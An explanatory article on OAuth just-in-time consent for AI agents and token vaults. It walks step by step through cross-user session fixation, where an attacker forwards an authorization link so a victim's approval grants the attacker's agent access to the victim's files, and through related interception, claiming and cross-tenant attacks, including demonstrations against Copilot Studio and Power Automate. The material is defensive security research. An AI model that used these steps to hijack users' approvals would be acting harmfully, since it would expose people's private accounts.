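# Just-in-time consent for AI agents: making sure the user who approves a tool is the user who asked for it

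## How an agent gets access to a tool for the first time

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling other software. Much of that software holds private data, such as email, files or code, in accounts that the agent can open only with the owner's permission. Just-in-time consent means asking for that permission when the agent first needs the tool. The request usually uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one service to act on their account at another without sharing a password.

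Suppose Alice has logged in to a web application with a built-in agent and asks it to summarize a contract in her Dropbox. The application has no credential for her Dropbox account, so the agent cannot fetch the file. Instead, it returns a link and asks her to open it and authorize access. Alice opens the link, logs in at Dropbox and approves the request, and the agent continues with the summary.

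Without OAuth, Alice would have to give the application her Dropbox password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft of the standard, lists several problems with this. The application has to store the password, typically in readable form, and it gets access to the whole account. Alice can revoke that access only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other application. Arcade.dev, a company that sells tool access for agents, names several other shortcuts that agent developers take: service accounts with far more permission than the task needs, credentials written into a server's configuration, and credentials that pass through a program on the user's own device.

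Asking for access only when a task needs it helps keep an application from collecting permissions it won't use. An application may offer dozens of tools of which Alice will use two, and a blanket request at sign-up would cover them all. Dropbox's *OAuth Guide* (2020) tells developers to request as little access as they can, warns that users may turn down a larger request, and suggests asking for more permission later if the application needs it. An agent's model also picks its tools while it works, so nobody can list beforehand which accounts a task will touch. Even if Alice approves access early, the application may have to ask her again during a task. AWS's *Obtain OAuth 2.0 access token*, a documentation page for Amazon's agent identity service, warns that a user can withdraw access at the provider without the service detecting it, and the application then has to send the user through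 approval again.

### The authorization-code flow

In OAuth, Alice is the resource owner, and the software requesting access is the client. Dropbox has an authorization server, which runs the login and approval pages and issues credentials, and a resource server, which holds the files. Here, "provider" covers both. Before any user arrives, the developer registers the client with Dropbox. Dropbox assigns the client a public client ID and a client secret, and records the addresses to which Dropbox may send users back.

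Alice's approval then runs as follows.

1. **Request.** The client builds the authorization link, which is the address of Dropbox's approval page with several values attached. They include the client ID, the permissions wanted, and the redirect address, where Dropbox is to send the browser afterwards. They also include the state, a value that the client makes up so that it can match the returning browser to the request it opened.

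2. **Login and consent.** Alice's browser opens the link. Dropbox compares the redirect address with the registered ones; the OAuth 2.1 draft demands a match character by character. Alice logs in with her Dropbox credentials, unless her browser already has a Dropbox session, and a consent page shows her what the application wants.

3. **Redirect.** Dropbox sends her browser to the redirect address and attaches two values: an authorization code, which is a short-lived credential, and the state exactly as it received it. Hardt and colleagues recommend that the code expire within ten minutes.

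4. **Exchange.** The client sends the code straight to Dropbox, server to server, and proves its own identity with the client secret. Dropbox returns an access token, the credential that opens the files. It may add a refresh token, which the client can trade for new access tokens later. Neither token passes through Alice's browser. Each code yields a token only once.

5. **Storage.** The client files the tokens under the user for whom it opened the request, and the agent repeats its call to Dropbox.

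Dropbox can skip the consent page in step 2. According to Dropbox, the redirects need no input if the user is logged in there and has not revoked an earlier approval. Alice therefore doesn't have to click again when a token expires, but this also means that just opening a link can be enough to complete an approval.

A safeguard called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) links step 1 to step 4. For each request the client draws a random string of 43 to 128 characters, the code verifier, and keeps it. The link carries only a hash of it, the code challenge:

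code challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(code verifier))

When the client exchanges the authorization code for a token, it sends the verifier itself. Dropbox hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge from the link. The verifier can't feasibly be recovered from the hash, so a thief who copies the code from a browser's history can't exchange it for a token. The OAuth 2.1 draft requires PKCE with narrow exceptions, while Dropbox's 2020 guide recommends it for applications that can't keep a client secret.

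One approval can last for weeks. According to AWS, access tokens commonly last one to two hours, and refresh tokens last about thirty days by default. While a valid refresh token is stored, Amazon's service fetches new access tokens without involving the user. So if step 5 records the wrong user, the mistake outlasts the first access token, and the owner of the files may get no further prompt that would expose it.

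### Application, token vault and provider

The steps above treat the client as a single program. When the application runs OAuth itself, the browser in step 3 returns to the application's own site with the cookie from Alice's login there. This logged-in state, called the application session, lets the application check that the browser returning from Dropbox is Alice's.

Many agents instead rely on a token vault, a service that runs OAuth and keeps the access tokens for many applications or agents. *Back to the Future*, a talk by Luo, Wang and colleagues at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, describes how platforms for building agents have split the client's role in two this way. A few years earlier, a handful of large companies ran the services that connected users' accounts, and each could manage tokens for its own users. Now many small developers build agents, every agent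 needs tokens for every tool, and OAuth is easy to get wrong, so the platforms offer vaults to handle it. A vault also keeps credentials off users' devices and away from the language model, which is the advantage Arcade.dev stresses.

The application now needs a way to refer to Alice's token without holding it. Vaults provide one with a connection, a stored record that ties one user of one application to one tool and its access token. For Alice it looks like this:

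| Field | Alice's connection |
|---|---|
| Connection ID | A label, such as "connection 1" |
| User | Alice's identifier in the application |
| Application | The application whose agent Alice uses |
| Tool | Dropbox |
| Token | Empty until an approval is complete |

Luo and colleagues describe the calls that fill the record. When the agent finds no token, the application sends the vault the tool's identifier, Alice's user identifier and an API key, which is a secret that identifies the application to the vault. The vault creates the record with an empty token field, creates a state that points to the record, and returns the connection ID and the authorization link. After the approval, the vault performs the exchange with Dropbox and fills in the token. From then on, the application sends the connection ID and its API key whenever the agent needs a file. Some vaults return the access token,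 while others call Dropbox themselves and return the result. The connection ID doesn't need to be secret, because a request also requires the API key.

A vault could instead act as an OAuth provider to the application, with one complete OAuth flow between the application and the vault and another between the vault and Dropbox. In this brokered design, the application still has the duties of an OAuth client. The connection design removes those duties, which is much of its appeal to developers, but the OAuth standards then don't cover the traffic between the application and the vault, and each vendor designs its own protocol.

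The split also leaves each party with only part of the information about Alice. The application has her login but doesn't receive Dropbox's redirect. The vault receives the redirect and the token, but its only information about Alice is an identifier that the application supplied before she opened the link. Dropbox has a Dropbox account and a client ID, with no record of who Alice is in the application.

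### Where the link and its identifiers travel

In an ordinary web application, Alice presses a "connect" button and the server redirects her browser to Dropbox. An agent often runs on a server with no browser, so the link has to reach her another way. AWS's simplest sample prints the link to a console with a request to copy and paste it. For production, the page with that sample lists three options: stream the link to the calling application, store it and notify the application, or store it until the application retrieves it. In the sample for the last option, the link expires after five minutes. In every case, the link is text that can be copied and sent to someone else.

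The link contains a pending authorization identifier, which identifies an approval that has started but not finished. In Alice's flow, it is the state. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier step that some clients add. The user first opens an address on the client's own site that contains a session identifier, and the site copies this identifier into a cookie before it redirects the browser to the provider. Whoever opens such a pre-authorization link takes on the session it identifies. Some products use other names for values with a similar purpose, such as flow_id at Arcade and session_uri at Amazon, and a login by typed code has a device code. The table lists the two identifiers alongside the other values in the flow, with a vault as the client.

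| Value | Who creates it | Where it travels |
|---|---|---|
| State | Token vault | The link in the chat, the address bar at Dropbox, the redirect back to the vault |
| Session identifier in a pre-authorization link | Token vault | The link in the chat, the address bar, then a cookie |
| Connection ID | Token vault | Between vault and application |
| Code verifier | Token vault | Straight from vault to Dropbox, in the exchange |
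| Authorization code | Dropbox | The address bar on the redirect, then from vault to Dropbox |
| Access token | Dropbox | From Dropbox to the vault, and in some designs on to the application |

Web addresses, and anything in them, can also be logged. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues), which the internet's standards body published in January 2025, notes that browser histories, proxy servers and operating systems all store them. It also tells designers to assume that an attacker can get a user to open any address at any time, for instance through an advertisement or a plausible email. So when a browser arrives with a valid state, that is poor evidence of who is using it.

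### What the provider's login leaves open

In step 2, Dropbox authenticates the holder of a Dropbox account. In step 3, a browser arrives at the vault with a code and a state. The state identifies connection 1, which is recorded under Alice's name because her request created it. Nothing in the redirect shows which user of the application is at the browser. The application's session cookie would show this, but the browser sends that cookie only to the application's site, and the vault is on a different site. Phone apps have the same problem for a different reason, as Würtele and colleagues note. The user has logged in inside the app, but the approval page opens in a separate browser that may have no session with the client.

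Now suppose Bob, another user of the same application, asks its agent for a Dropbox file. The vault creates connection 2 in Bob's name and returns a link. Bob sends the link to Alice, and she opens it. Dropbox logs Alice in, or skips the consent page if she already has a session and an earlier approval. Her browser then carries the code back to the vault with Bob's state. The vault exchanges the code for a token and stores it in connection 2, so Bob's agent can now read Alice's files. Researchers call this cross-user session fixation, or COSF. *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 40 vendors vulnerable to it.

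OAuth gives the vault little support for looking up the owner of the Dropbox account and comparing that person with the user on the record. Hardt and colleagues state that OAuth is an authorization protocol and does not authenticate users, and they caution developers against treating an identifier fetched with an access token as a login. The comparison would also fail for honest users, since Alice may well log in to the application with a work address and keep her contracts in a personal Dropbox account.

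The missing safeguard is user binding, the enforced rule that a connection becomes active only if the same application user started and finished the approval. Other safeguards are easy to mistake for it because an approval can have any of three good properties without the others.

**The identifier is hard to guess.** *RFC 6749*, the original OAuth 2.0 standard (Hardt, 2012), limits the chance of guessing a token or code to 2⁻¹²⁸ and recommends 2⁻¹⁶⁰. When the state serves as a security check, it must contain a value that is just as hard to guess. This stops Bob from finding the state of an approval that Alice has under way, but he doesn't need it because the application gave him a valid state of his own when he asked for a file.

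Bob forwards the link exactly as the vault wrote it, so a signature on the state will verify and the redirect address will match. Lodderstedt and colleagues require the client to protect the state against alteration and swapping if it carries information whose integrity matters, and they suggest signing it, encrypting it, or binding it to the browser session. Exact matching of the redirect address prevents an attacker from diverting the code to their own site. The PKCE check also passes, because PKCE protects the steps from the authorization request to the exchange of the code, and Alice's browser both makes that request and brings back the code. Bob's part is over before the request is made, as Luo and colleagues stress in answer to developers who expect PKCE to solve the problem.

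Checking that the person who finishes a request is the person who started it requires comparing the application user who opened the request with the application user at the browser when it returns. Hardt's 2012 standard came close to requiring this comparison. It has the client bind the `state` value to the browser's login session, for instance with a hash of the session cookie, to stop an attacker from planting the attacker's own account in a victim's session. In an application that runs OAuth itself, that check would also catch Bob, because a `state` value derived from his cookie would not match Alice's.

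A vault on another site has no such cookie to hash. In the design that Luo and colleagues describe, the vault binds the state to the connection. That check passes even when Alice opens Bob's link, because Bob's state belongs to Bob's connection. Adding a cookie at the vault doesn't help if its value came from the link, because Alice's browser then picks up Bob's session on the way to Dropbox. To check that the same user asked and approved, the vault needs the application to report who is logged in at the end. One way is a verification redirect, which returns the browser to the application after the user approves access at the provider.

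## The 2026 study that found 40 vendors open to consent hijacking

Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Samsung Research America identified the 40 vendors. Samsung had been looking into the problem since 2019. *One Hack to Rule Them All* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a Black Hat talk, reported tests of 25 integration platforms, which link a user's accounts elsewhere so that a voice assistant or an automated workflow can act on them. Sixteen of the 25 let one user capture another user's approval. In 2025 the group turned to the token vaults behind AI agents, and the full paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026.

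### Mallory's request and Alice's approval

The example of Bob's forwarded link outlined the attack. The full version follows, with Mallory (the usual name for an attacker in security writing) in place of Bob.

1. Mallory logs in to the application under her own account and asks its agent for a Dropbox file. The vault creates a connection in her name and returns the authorization link.
2. Instead of opening the link, Mallory sends it to Alice, for instance in an email about a shared document.
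3. Alice opens the link, and her browser goes to Dropbox's own approval page. She logs in if she has to and agrees to the request.
4. Alice's browser returns to the vault with a code for Alice's Dropbox and the state from Mallory's request. The vault exchanges the code and stores the token in Mallory's connection.
5. Mallory repeats her question. The agent finds a token under her name and fetches files from Alice's Dropbox.

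Every page Alice sees in step 3 is genuine. The address belongs to Dropbox, and the consent page shows a real application registered there and doesn't mention Mallory. Alice also can't see the traffic between the application and the vault, as Luo and colleagues noted in their 2025 talk, so approving through a vault looks the same to her as approving in ordinary OAuth. The standard advice against phishing, to check the address before typing a password, doesn't protect her. If she later looks at her own account in the application, she finds no new connection, because the token went to Mallory's account.

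Mallory needs an account at the application and a way to get Alice to open a link. Mallory never learns Alice's password or handles the code. Alice doesn't need an account at the application, because the vault identifies the user from the state alone.

### A link that carries the session

In their 2024 talk, Luo and colleagues traced the flaw to workarounds for a missing login cookie. For phone apps, some developers write the user's session into the state, as in the steps above. For websites whose login and OAuth component run on different domains, some put a session identifier into a link to the second domain.

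Würtele and colleagues describe how this pre-authorization link changes the attack. Mallory sends Alice an address on the client's own site instead of the Dropbox address, and Alice's browser receives a cookie for Mallory's session before going on to Dropbox. When the browser returns from Dropbox, the client reads the cookie and stores the token for Mallory.

If the state contains the session, the client picks up Mallory's identity only when Alice's browser returns from Dropbox. With a pre-authorization link, the client picks it up before Alice reaches Dropbox, which makes the flaw harder to spot in an audit. The client can generate a fresh random state when Alice's browser arrives, tie it to a cookie in that browser, and compare the two on return. That comparison works correctly, so a reviewer who checks nothing else can miss the flaw.

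### How silent approval cuts the attack to one click

Alice can still refuse if Dropbox shows her a consent page. But if Dropbox skips that page (silent approval) because she approved the same client before, her click on Mallory's link completes the attack.

Some providers don't ask for consent when they trust the client. According to Luo and colleagues' 2024 talk, Microsoft showed no consent page when one of its own products requested access to another. They used this against Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for automated workflows. When a victim clicked a link, the group gained access to the victim's Outlook and set up a workflow that forwarded all the victim's email. A second click exposed secrets in Azure Key Vault, where companies keep passwords and encryption keys. For the demonstration, the group combined a session in the link with a malicious tool they had added to the platform.

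Power Automate's link asked Microsoft to show a page for choosing an account, but the group's tool replaced that instruction with one to show no page. A developer who adds such an instruction to force a visible prompt therefore relies on a part of the request that an attacker may be able to change.

Of the 25 platforms in the 2024 tests, 19 had an account-linking flaw that needed only one click. When the provider shows a consent page, Mallory also has to get Alice's agreement, which makes the attack less certain. But an agent that asks for tools as it needs them accustoms users to approving such requests. If Alice uses the application every day, another request from it will hardly surprise her.

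### Why a correct state check and PKCE both pass

The safety of an approval depends on who fills three roles. *U* is the application user who asks for the tool, *R* is the person whose browser sends the authorization request to the provider, and *C* is the person whose browser returns with the code. A state tied to a browser session tests whether *R* = *C*, and PKCE tests whether the code exchange belongs to the same authorization request. User binding requires *U* = *C*. In Mallory's attack, *U* is Mallory, but *R* and *C* are both Alice.

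The table follows the values through each check.

| Check | What the vault or provider compares | What it finds during the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State against the connection | The state in the redirect and the state on record | The value from Mallory's request, twice | Pass |
| State against a cookie, after a pre-authorization link | The session that owns the state and the session in the cookie | Mallory's session, twice | Pass |
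| PKCE | The hash of the code verifier and the challenge in the link | Two values from the same request | Pass |
| User binding | The user who asked and the user at the browser on return | Mallory and Alice | Fail |

The OAuth standards require a client to tie the state to the browser's session, and Luo and colleagues write that most developers do this correctly. The weakness is in the session itself. When the session comes from a value in a web address, it identifies only the request, so anyone with the address can complete it.

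PKCE does stop a similar, older attack called login cross-site request forgery (login CSRF). In that attack, Mallory begins an approval with her own Dropbox account, keeps the code, and plants it in a flow Alice has started. Alice's client sends Dropbox the code verifier from Alice's request, but the code is tied to the challenge from Mallory's request, so Dropbox refuses the exchange. Cross-user session fixation involves only one request, so the verifier matches.

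Login CSRF leaves Alice working in Mallory's account, while session fixation gives Mallory access to Alice's. Würtele and colleagues rate session fixation as more severe, partly because the attacker ends up with the victim's resources.

Santh's *Pre-authentication session fixation in Vaultwarden SSO* (2026) documents the same gap in an ordinary login. Vaultwarden is a self-hosted password manager. Its single sign-on used PKCE but didn't tie the login to the browser that started it. An attacker without an account could start a login on the server, lead a victim through it, and take over the victim's account. Another researcher had reported the flaw two months before Santh, and version 1.36.0 fixes it.

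Developers who recognize the term "session fixation" may try the standard fix, which is to renew the session identifier at login. In the classic attack, Mallory visits a website without logging in and receives session 123. She plants that identifier in Alice's browser. When Alice logs in, the website marks session 123 as Alice's, and Mallory, who still has the identifier, can access Alice's account. Renewal prevents this because the website gives Alice's browser a new identifier, say 456, when she logs in. Session 123 stays anonymous, so it doesn't give Mallory access to Alice's account.

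In the OAuth attack, the session already belongs to Mallory when Alice receives it, because the vault created it from Mallory's login. If the vault gives Alice's browser a new identifier, that identifier still leads to Mallory's connection, and the token is still stored there. Mallory no longer needs the old identifier, because she collects the files through her own account.

### Three ways to misuse a pending authorization identifier

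Mallory's forwarded link is one of three ways to misuse a pending authorization identifier. Each way needs a different defence, and a product that blocks one can remain open to another.

In **luring**, the attack described so far, Mallory starts the request and Alice finishes it, which gives Mallory's user access to Alice's Dropbox. Luo and colleagues found this flaw at 40 vendors.

In **interception**, the attacker instead approves a request that the victim started. Alice asks her agent for a Dropbox file and receives an approval link. Mallory obtains the link, perhaps from a log or a shared chat, or guesses its identifier. Before Alice finishes, Mallory opens the approval page in her own browser and approves access to her own Dropbox. The vault stores the resulting token under Alice's name. Alice's agent now works in Mallory's Dropbox, so Mallory can read whatever the agent saves there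 and plant files for it to read.

A long random identifier prevents guessing, but it gives no protection once someone has copied the link. Some developers still use predictable values, which *1 Click, Zero Permission* (2026), from the software security company Snyk, lists among the flaws that remain in products with a state check.

The count of 40 doesn't include interception. The group's 2024 talk describes another attack with the same outcome, cross-app OAuth request forgery (CORF). In CORF, a malicious tool on the platform sends Alice's browser back to the platform with a code for Mallory's account. The attack works on platforms that use only the redirect address to identify which tool Alice is connecting, so Mallory doesn't need to intercept or guess anything.

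**Claiming** is possible when a vault uses a verification redirect and waits for the application's report before assigning the token. While the vault waits, Mallory may be able to claim the finished approval under her own login.

In their 2025 talk, Luo and colleagues showed how this happens when a vault lets the attacker choose the final redirect address. Mallory starts a request and sets that address to a page she controls. Alice opens the link and approves, and her browser sends the authorization code to Mallory's page. Mallory can then open the application's real address in her own browser, using that code and her own state. The application correctly reports that Mallory is logged in, and the vault records Mallory as the requester, so the two users match even though Alice gave the approval.

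The group found this kind of leak in two Microsoft products. In Power Apps, the allowed addresses included a community page where an attacker could place a script to read the code. In Azure's portal, an attacker could direct the browser to an old version of a redirect page that passed the code to whatever window had opened it. Microsoft rated one flaw critical and the other important. A vault can prevent the leak by accepting only exact, registered addresses for the last redirect, or by not letting the user control the address at all.

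| Misuse | Who asks for the tool | Who approves | Who gains access to what | Measured by the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luring | Mallory | Alice | Mallory's user, to Alice's tool account | 40 vendors in the 2026 paper |
| Interception | Alice | Mallory | Alice's user, to Mallory's tool account | Not counted, though CORF has the same outcome |
| Claiming | Mallory, in the published cases | Alice | Mallory's user, to Alice's tool account | 2 cases in the 2025 talk |

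### OASIS, a scanner for Android apps

Luo and colleagues built OASIS, the OAuth Session Integrity Scanner, to look for luring in products beyond those they could test by hand. It examines the code of Android apps in two phases, without running them.

In its first phase, OASIS searches AndroZoo, a large archive of Android apps, for apps that link accounts. It looks for screens that show a tool's name next to its logo, as a list of available connections would. It then discards apps that exchange the authorization code on the phone itself, because they have no server that could store the token under the wrong user. It also discards apps that open the tool's own app on the same phone, because the approval doesn't go through a browser as usual.

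In the second phase, OASIS checks how each remaining app handles the redirect back from the provider. If the browser returns to the app with the code and the state, the app can check that its own user began the request. OASIS therefore searches each app for code that reads both values from the redirect address. It ignores code that also reads an ID token, because that is a sign of a login rather than a request for access to a tool. It counts an app with a suitable handler as secure and reports every other app as vulnerable.

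The group tested the scanner on 27 apps in which they had verified account linking.

| | OASIS reported "vulnerable" | OASIS reported "secure" |
|---|---|---|
| App was vulnerable | 20 | 3 |
| App was secure | 0 | 4 |

OASIS found 20 of the 23 vulnerable apps (87%) and correctly cleared all four secure ones. That made it right about 24 of the 27 apps, only one more than a scanner that calls every app vulnerable. Its advantage over such a scanner is the absence of false positives, which is encouraging but rests on just four apps. A scanner that wrongly flags half of all secure apps would still clear all four about one time in sixteen.

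The three misses follow from the rule in the second phase. Each of those apps must have contained code that read both the authorization code and the state, or OASIS would have flagged it. Reading the values doesn't guarantee that the app compares them with its own user's session. OASIS could also flag a safe app, such as one that leaves the redirect to its server and has the user log in again in the browser. Its results are best used to decide which apps to test by hand.

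### From 16 platforms to 40 vendors

The 2025 talk covered seven token services, five of which were open to cross-user session fixation. At the time of the talk, two of the five had fixed the flaw and one was working on it. The other two services, both Microsoft's, were secure against this attack. For one of them, the slides point to a security advisory on phishing that Microsoft published in 2018, so at least one large vendor had recognized the danger seven years before the talk.

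In October 2025, Luo told the working group that maintains the OAuth standards that "35+ vendors" were open to consent hijacking. The 2026 paper raised the count to 40. These vendors fall into three groups: applications that connect to outside tools, integration platforms, and infrastructure for AI agents. OASIS can only examine Android apps, so it can't account for all 40 vendors.

The group reported the flaws to vendors before publication. Arcade.dev, one of the affected companies, says it was first in contact with the researchers about this work in April 2025 and had to redesign its authorization flow. Microsoft and Amazon, whose agent service appears in the group's video demonstrations, have also adopted countermeasures. All 40 vendors' products were vulnerable when the group examined them, but many may no longer be.

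The flaw is hard to blame on one company, because most products were vulnerable in each group for which the researchers gave a total: 16 of 25 integration platforms, 5 of 7 token services, and 23 of the 27 Android apps in the OASIS test. But the platforms were mostly well-known brands, and the apps had passed the scanner's filters, so these proportions don't apply to all software that links accounts. The 40 vendors also differ greatly in size, and the count doesn't measure how many users were exposed.

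The study also doesn't measure how often anyone uses the attack. The researchers tested whether products would accept an approval from the wrong person. They didn't search for victims, or measure how many people would open such a link and how many of those had an earlier approval in place. Such figures would be hard to collect. In Dropbox's records, Alice's approval of Mallory's request looks like any other, because it comes from her account and browser and names a registered client. The vault receives a valid state and a valid code. In the application, Mallory appears to have connected a Dropbox account under a different name, as many honest users do. A lack of reported victims is therefore weak evidence that attackers haven't used the flaw.

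The group received $35,850 in bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws. That averages about $900 for each of the 40 vendors, although many companies pay no bounties. The 2024 work, which included other kinds of flaws, earned more than $50,000. A company has little reason to pay for a flaw it considers harmless, so the bounties support the claim that the attack works on real products, though they don't measure the damage it could do.

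### Eight token services with flaws between tenants

A connection links a user, an application and a tool, and cross-user session fixation puts the wrong user into it. Luo and colleagues also found that eight token services for AI agents have flaws that mix up the application or the tool. They call these flaws cross-tenant, a tenant being a customer of the vault, usually a developer who runs an application on it. The attacker is also a tenant, and most vaults let any developer become one.

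One flaw, client ID confusion, arises when a vault registers with Dropbox once and uses the same client ID for every tenant to save developers from registering themselves. Dropbox then can't distinguish the tenants' applications. If Alice has approved an honest application at this vault and later opens a link from an attacker's application there, Dropbox treats the request as coming from a client she already trusts and approves it without asking her. Giving each application its own client ID fixes this.

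A shared client ID also makes Mallory's original attack easier. Alice's earlier approval could have been for any application that uses the vault, so Mallory's link may work in one click even if Alice has never heard of the application that Mallory uses.

The other flaw is cross-app OAuth account takeover, or COAT. Luo, Wang and colleagues had examined it in *Universal Cross-app Attacks* on platforms with open marketplaces, where outsiders can publish tools. With a vault, the attacker doesn't need a marketplace, because any tenant can add its own tool. The attack starts when Alice opens a link for the attacker's tool. The attacker's approval page immediately redirects her browser to Dropbox with a request that names an honest application but carries the state from the attacker's tool. Dropbox returns a code to the vault's redirect address. If all tenants and tools share that address, the vault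 can use only the state to determine which tool the code is for. It looks up the state, finds the attacker's tool, and sends the code to the attacker's server for exchange.

To prevent this, the vault needs a separate redirect address for each tool of each tenant, and it has to check that the code arrived at the address that belongs to the tool in the state. An optional OAuth extension lets a provider identify itself in the redirect, but few providers have adopted it.

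In their 2025 talk, the group demonstrated COAT on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. The target agent was restricted to people from its owner's organization, and the researchers' attempt to log in failed. They then built another agent on the same service and sent a link to a user of the target agent. One click on the link sent that user's authorization code to the researchers' server. They used the code to log in to the target agent as that user, with access to the user's data and tools. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

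User binding doesn't solve either problem. With client ID confusion, the application that would report the user's identity belongs to the attacker. With COAT, the check can come too late. In the 2024 demonstration, Power Automate detected at the end of the flow that the wrong user had returned, but by then it had sent the authorization code to the attackers' server.

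## Two repairs to the OAuth standards, in 2009 and 2026

Mallory's attack is older than token vaults. In April 2009, the developers who maintained OAuth learned that one user could start an approval and get another user to grant it. Two months later, they replaced the protocol with a repaired version. It stopped one form of the attack but left application developers to prevent another. Luo and colleagues found the second form at 40 vendors. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes internet standards, now addresses it.

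### The flaw of April 2009

The first version of OAuth, from December 2007, had no authorization code and no state. It used a request token, a value that the provider issues to identify one request for access. Hammer-Lahav (2010), in *The OAuth 1.0 Protocol*, explains the protocol with a website that prints photos (the client) and a site that stores them (the provider). With Alice as the user, the original version worked like this:

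1. The printing site asks the photo site, server to server, for a request token and a matching secret.
2. The printing site sends Alice's browser to the photo site's approval page. The address contains the request token and can also contain the callback, which is the address for her return.
3. Alice logs in and approves. The photo site marks the request token as approved and sends her browser to the callback.
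4. The printing site exchanges the request token and its secret for an access token.

The request token was the same before and after the approval, so whoever had it at the start could also use it at the end. The advisory, reproduced in CGISecurity's *OAuth Session Fixation Security Flaw Discovered* (2009), describes how an attacker could exploit this. Mallory logs in at the printing site and starts a request, but saves the approval link instead of following it. She gets Alice to open the link, and Alice approves the request on the photo site's real page. Mallory then returns to the printing site with the saved request token, and the site completes the exchange and shows her Alice's photos.

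Twitter switched off its OAuth support on April 22, and Yahoo did the same. Liquidmatrix Security Digest reported that the advisory came out early the next morning. In his link post *OAuth Security Advisory 2009.1*, the developer Simon Willison called the flaw a "show-stopper" and advised readers not to start an OAuth flow from an untrusted location.

The advisory warned that the printing site's protections against forged requests wouldn't stop this attack. Mallory starts the request and returns at the end in her own browser, with her own login cookie, so even a check that the same application user did both would pass. This is a claiming attack, in which Mallory collects an approval that Alice gave.

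### A fixed callback and a verifier

Hammer-Lahav, who edited the specification, proposed two fixes on the OAuth mailing list. The first, signing the approval link, would have required a large rewrite of the specification and separate flows for clients that can open a browser and those that can't. The second, signing the callback, required only a few changes, and the group chose it for OAuth 1.0 Revision A, or 1.0a.

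The first change moves the callback from step 2 to step 1. The printing site now includes the return address in its signed request to the photo site, so Mallory can't alter it by editing the link. The photo site confirms in its reply that it received the callback, which also shows that it uses the repaired version.

The second change adds a verifier, an unguessable value that the photo site creates after Alice approves. The photo site attaches it to the callback, and Alice's browser carries it to the printing site, which must present it in step 4. Mallory still has the request token, but she can't finish without the verifier, which went to Alice's browser.

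Each change depends on the other. If Mallory could still choose the callback, she could have the photo site send the verifier to her own page. If the photo site stopped her from choosing the callback but added no verifier, she could open the callback address herself once Alice had approved.

According to Hammer-Lahav, the verifier is meant to ensure that the person who grants access is the person who returns to the client. It doesn't show that this person started the request. Keane, another participant on the list, had divided the flow into three moments, when a user starts at the client, approves at the provider, and returns to the client. In Keane's view, the specification had to connect the approval to either the start or the return. Revision A connects it to the return, which is enough only if the client then gives the token to the user who returned.

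### The attack that Revision A left open

Darren Bounds, a contributor to the specification, pointed out the remaining gap on April 30, 2009, a few hours after the first draft of Revision A (exchange preserved in a reply by Myers, 2009). Bounds imagined an application that posts to Twitter for its users and records the owner of each request when the request is opened. Mallory starts a request and puts the approval link on her blog. A visitor opens the link, approves at Twitter, and returns to the application with a valid verifier. The application looks up the request, finds Mallory recorded as its owner, and gives her access to the visitor's Twitter account.

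This is luring, the attack from the 2026 study. The table compares it with the attack in the advisory.

| Attack | Who starts | Who approves | Who returns | Under the original OAuth 1.0 | Under Revision A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming, in the advisory | Mallory | Alice | Mallory | Works | Fails, because Mallory has no verifier |
| Luring, as Bounds described it | Mallory | Alice | Alice | Works if the client records the owner at the start | Works if the client records the owner at the start |

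Hammer-Lahav called the mistake "early binding" and promised to cover it in the specification's security advice, but wrote that the only way to prevent it was not to do it and that "there is no cure for bad developers." Myers disagreed, arguing that most developers would download a library and start work without reading the specification, or would skim past a warning about a term they didn't know. Myers wanted library authors to build the safe sequence into their code. The 2026 count supports Myers's view, since a few careless developers are unlikely to explain a mistake found at 40 vendors.

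The group also disagreed about what the client should check. In early May, Brian Eaton proposed that clients verify that the user who begins the flow is the user who completes it. Bounds (2009) considered this "nice to have" but unnecessary, because a client could ignore who started and give the token to whoever returned. That method stops luring, because Alice's token goes to Alice, but it doesn't stop the reverse attack, login CSRF, which connects Alice's user to Mallory's account. Eaton's check catches both attacks. A token vault can't use Bounds's simpler method because it can't identify the application user who has returned.

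Another proposal, from Jeff (2009), would have made early binding fail by replacing the request token with a different one after the approval. A client that had stored the first token under Mallory's name would have found no match for the second. The published protocol kept the original request token, so a client that stored it early still links it to Mallory.

Sakimura (2009), in *Relationship between OAuth and CX, and OAuth vulnerability*, argued that both official proposals fixed a vulnerability without addressing the underlying problem, which was OAuth's assumption that the same person was present at every step. Sakimura suggested that the client send the provider the name of the user who made the request, and that the provider display it prominently. Alice might then notice Mallory's name on the approval page. This gives the victim information that OAuth still doesn't provide, but it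 helps only if she reads the page, and it does nothing when the provider skips that page.

The 2010 text of the protocol covers fifteen security topics, but early binding is not one of them. The closest passage, on forged requests, advises clients to verify that the user at the client's site "intended to complete" the process, but leaves the methods for doing so out of scope. Intention is much harder to test than the specific comparison between two users in Eaton's sentence.

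The 2010 text also covers silent approval, but discusses its danger only when someone has stolen the client's credentials. With early binding, Mallory doesn't need stolen credentials, because the honest client makes the request for her.

Some providers also shortened the life of request tokens to a few minutes, according to Apache's notes for Shindig, its software for running small applications inside web pages. This gives an attacker less time to find a victim, but an honest user's token may also expire before they click the approval link on a page. The same can happen when an agent leaves a link in a chat.

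Some software still had the original flaw after the repair. SimpleSAMLphp's *Session fixation attack against the OAuth Request Token approval flow*, security advisory 201612-04, reports it in the OAuth module of a widely used login package. In January 2016 someone also reported a session fixation attack on User-Managed Access, a protocol built on OAuth. Kantara Initiative's *Understanding the Session Fixation Attack on UMA Claims-Gathering and the Provided Mitigation* records that the protocol's working group had to add a defence to the specification.

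### How OAuth 2.0 came to treat the problem as request forgery

OAuth 2.0 dropped the request token, so the client now writes the authorization link itself without first asking the provider for a token. *Why does OAuth need request tokens?*, an essay that proposed such a simplification, acknowledged that the client would then have to attach a value to the return address to make sure that the user who came back was the user it had sent out.

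In OAuth 2.0, the authorization code serves the same purpose as the verifier, and the state parameter carries the value the essay had asked for. But the standard describes the parameter's security purpose as preventing cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which an attacker causes a victim's browser to send a request the victim didn't intend.

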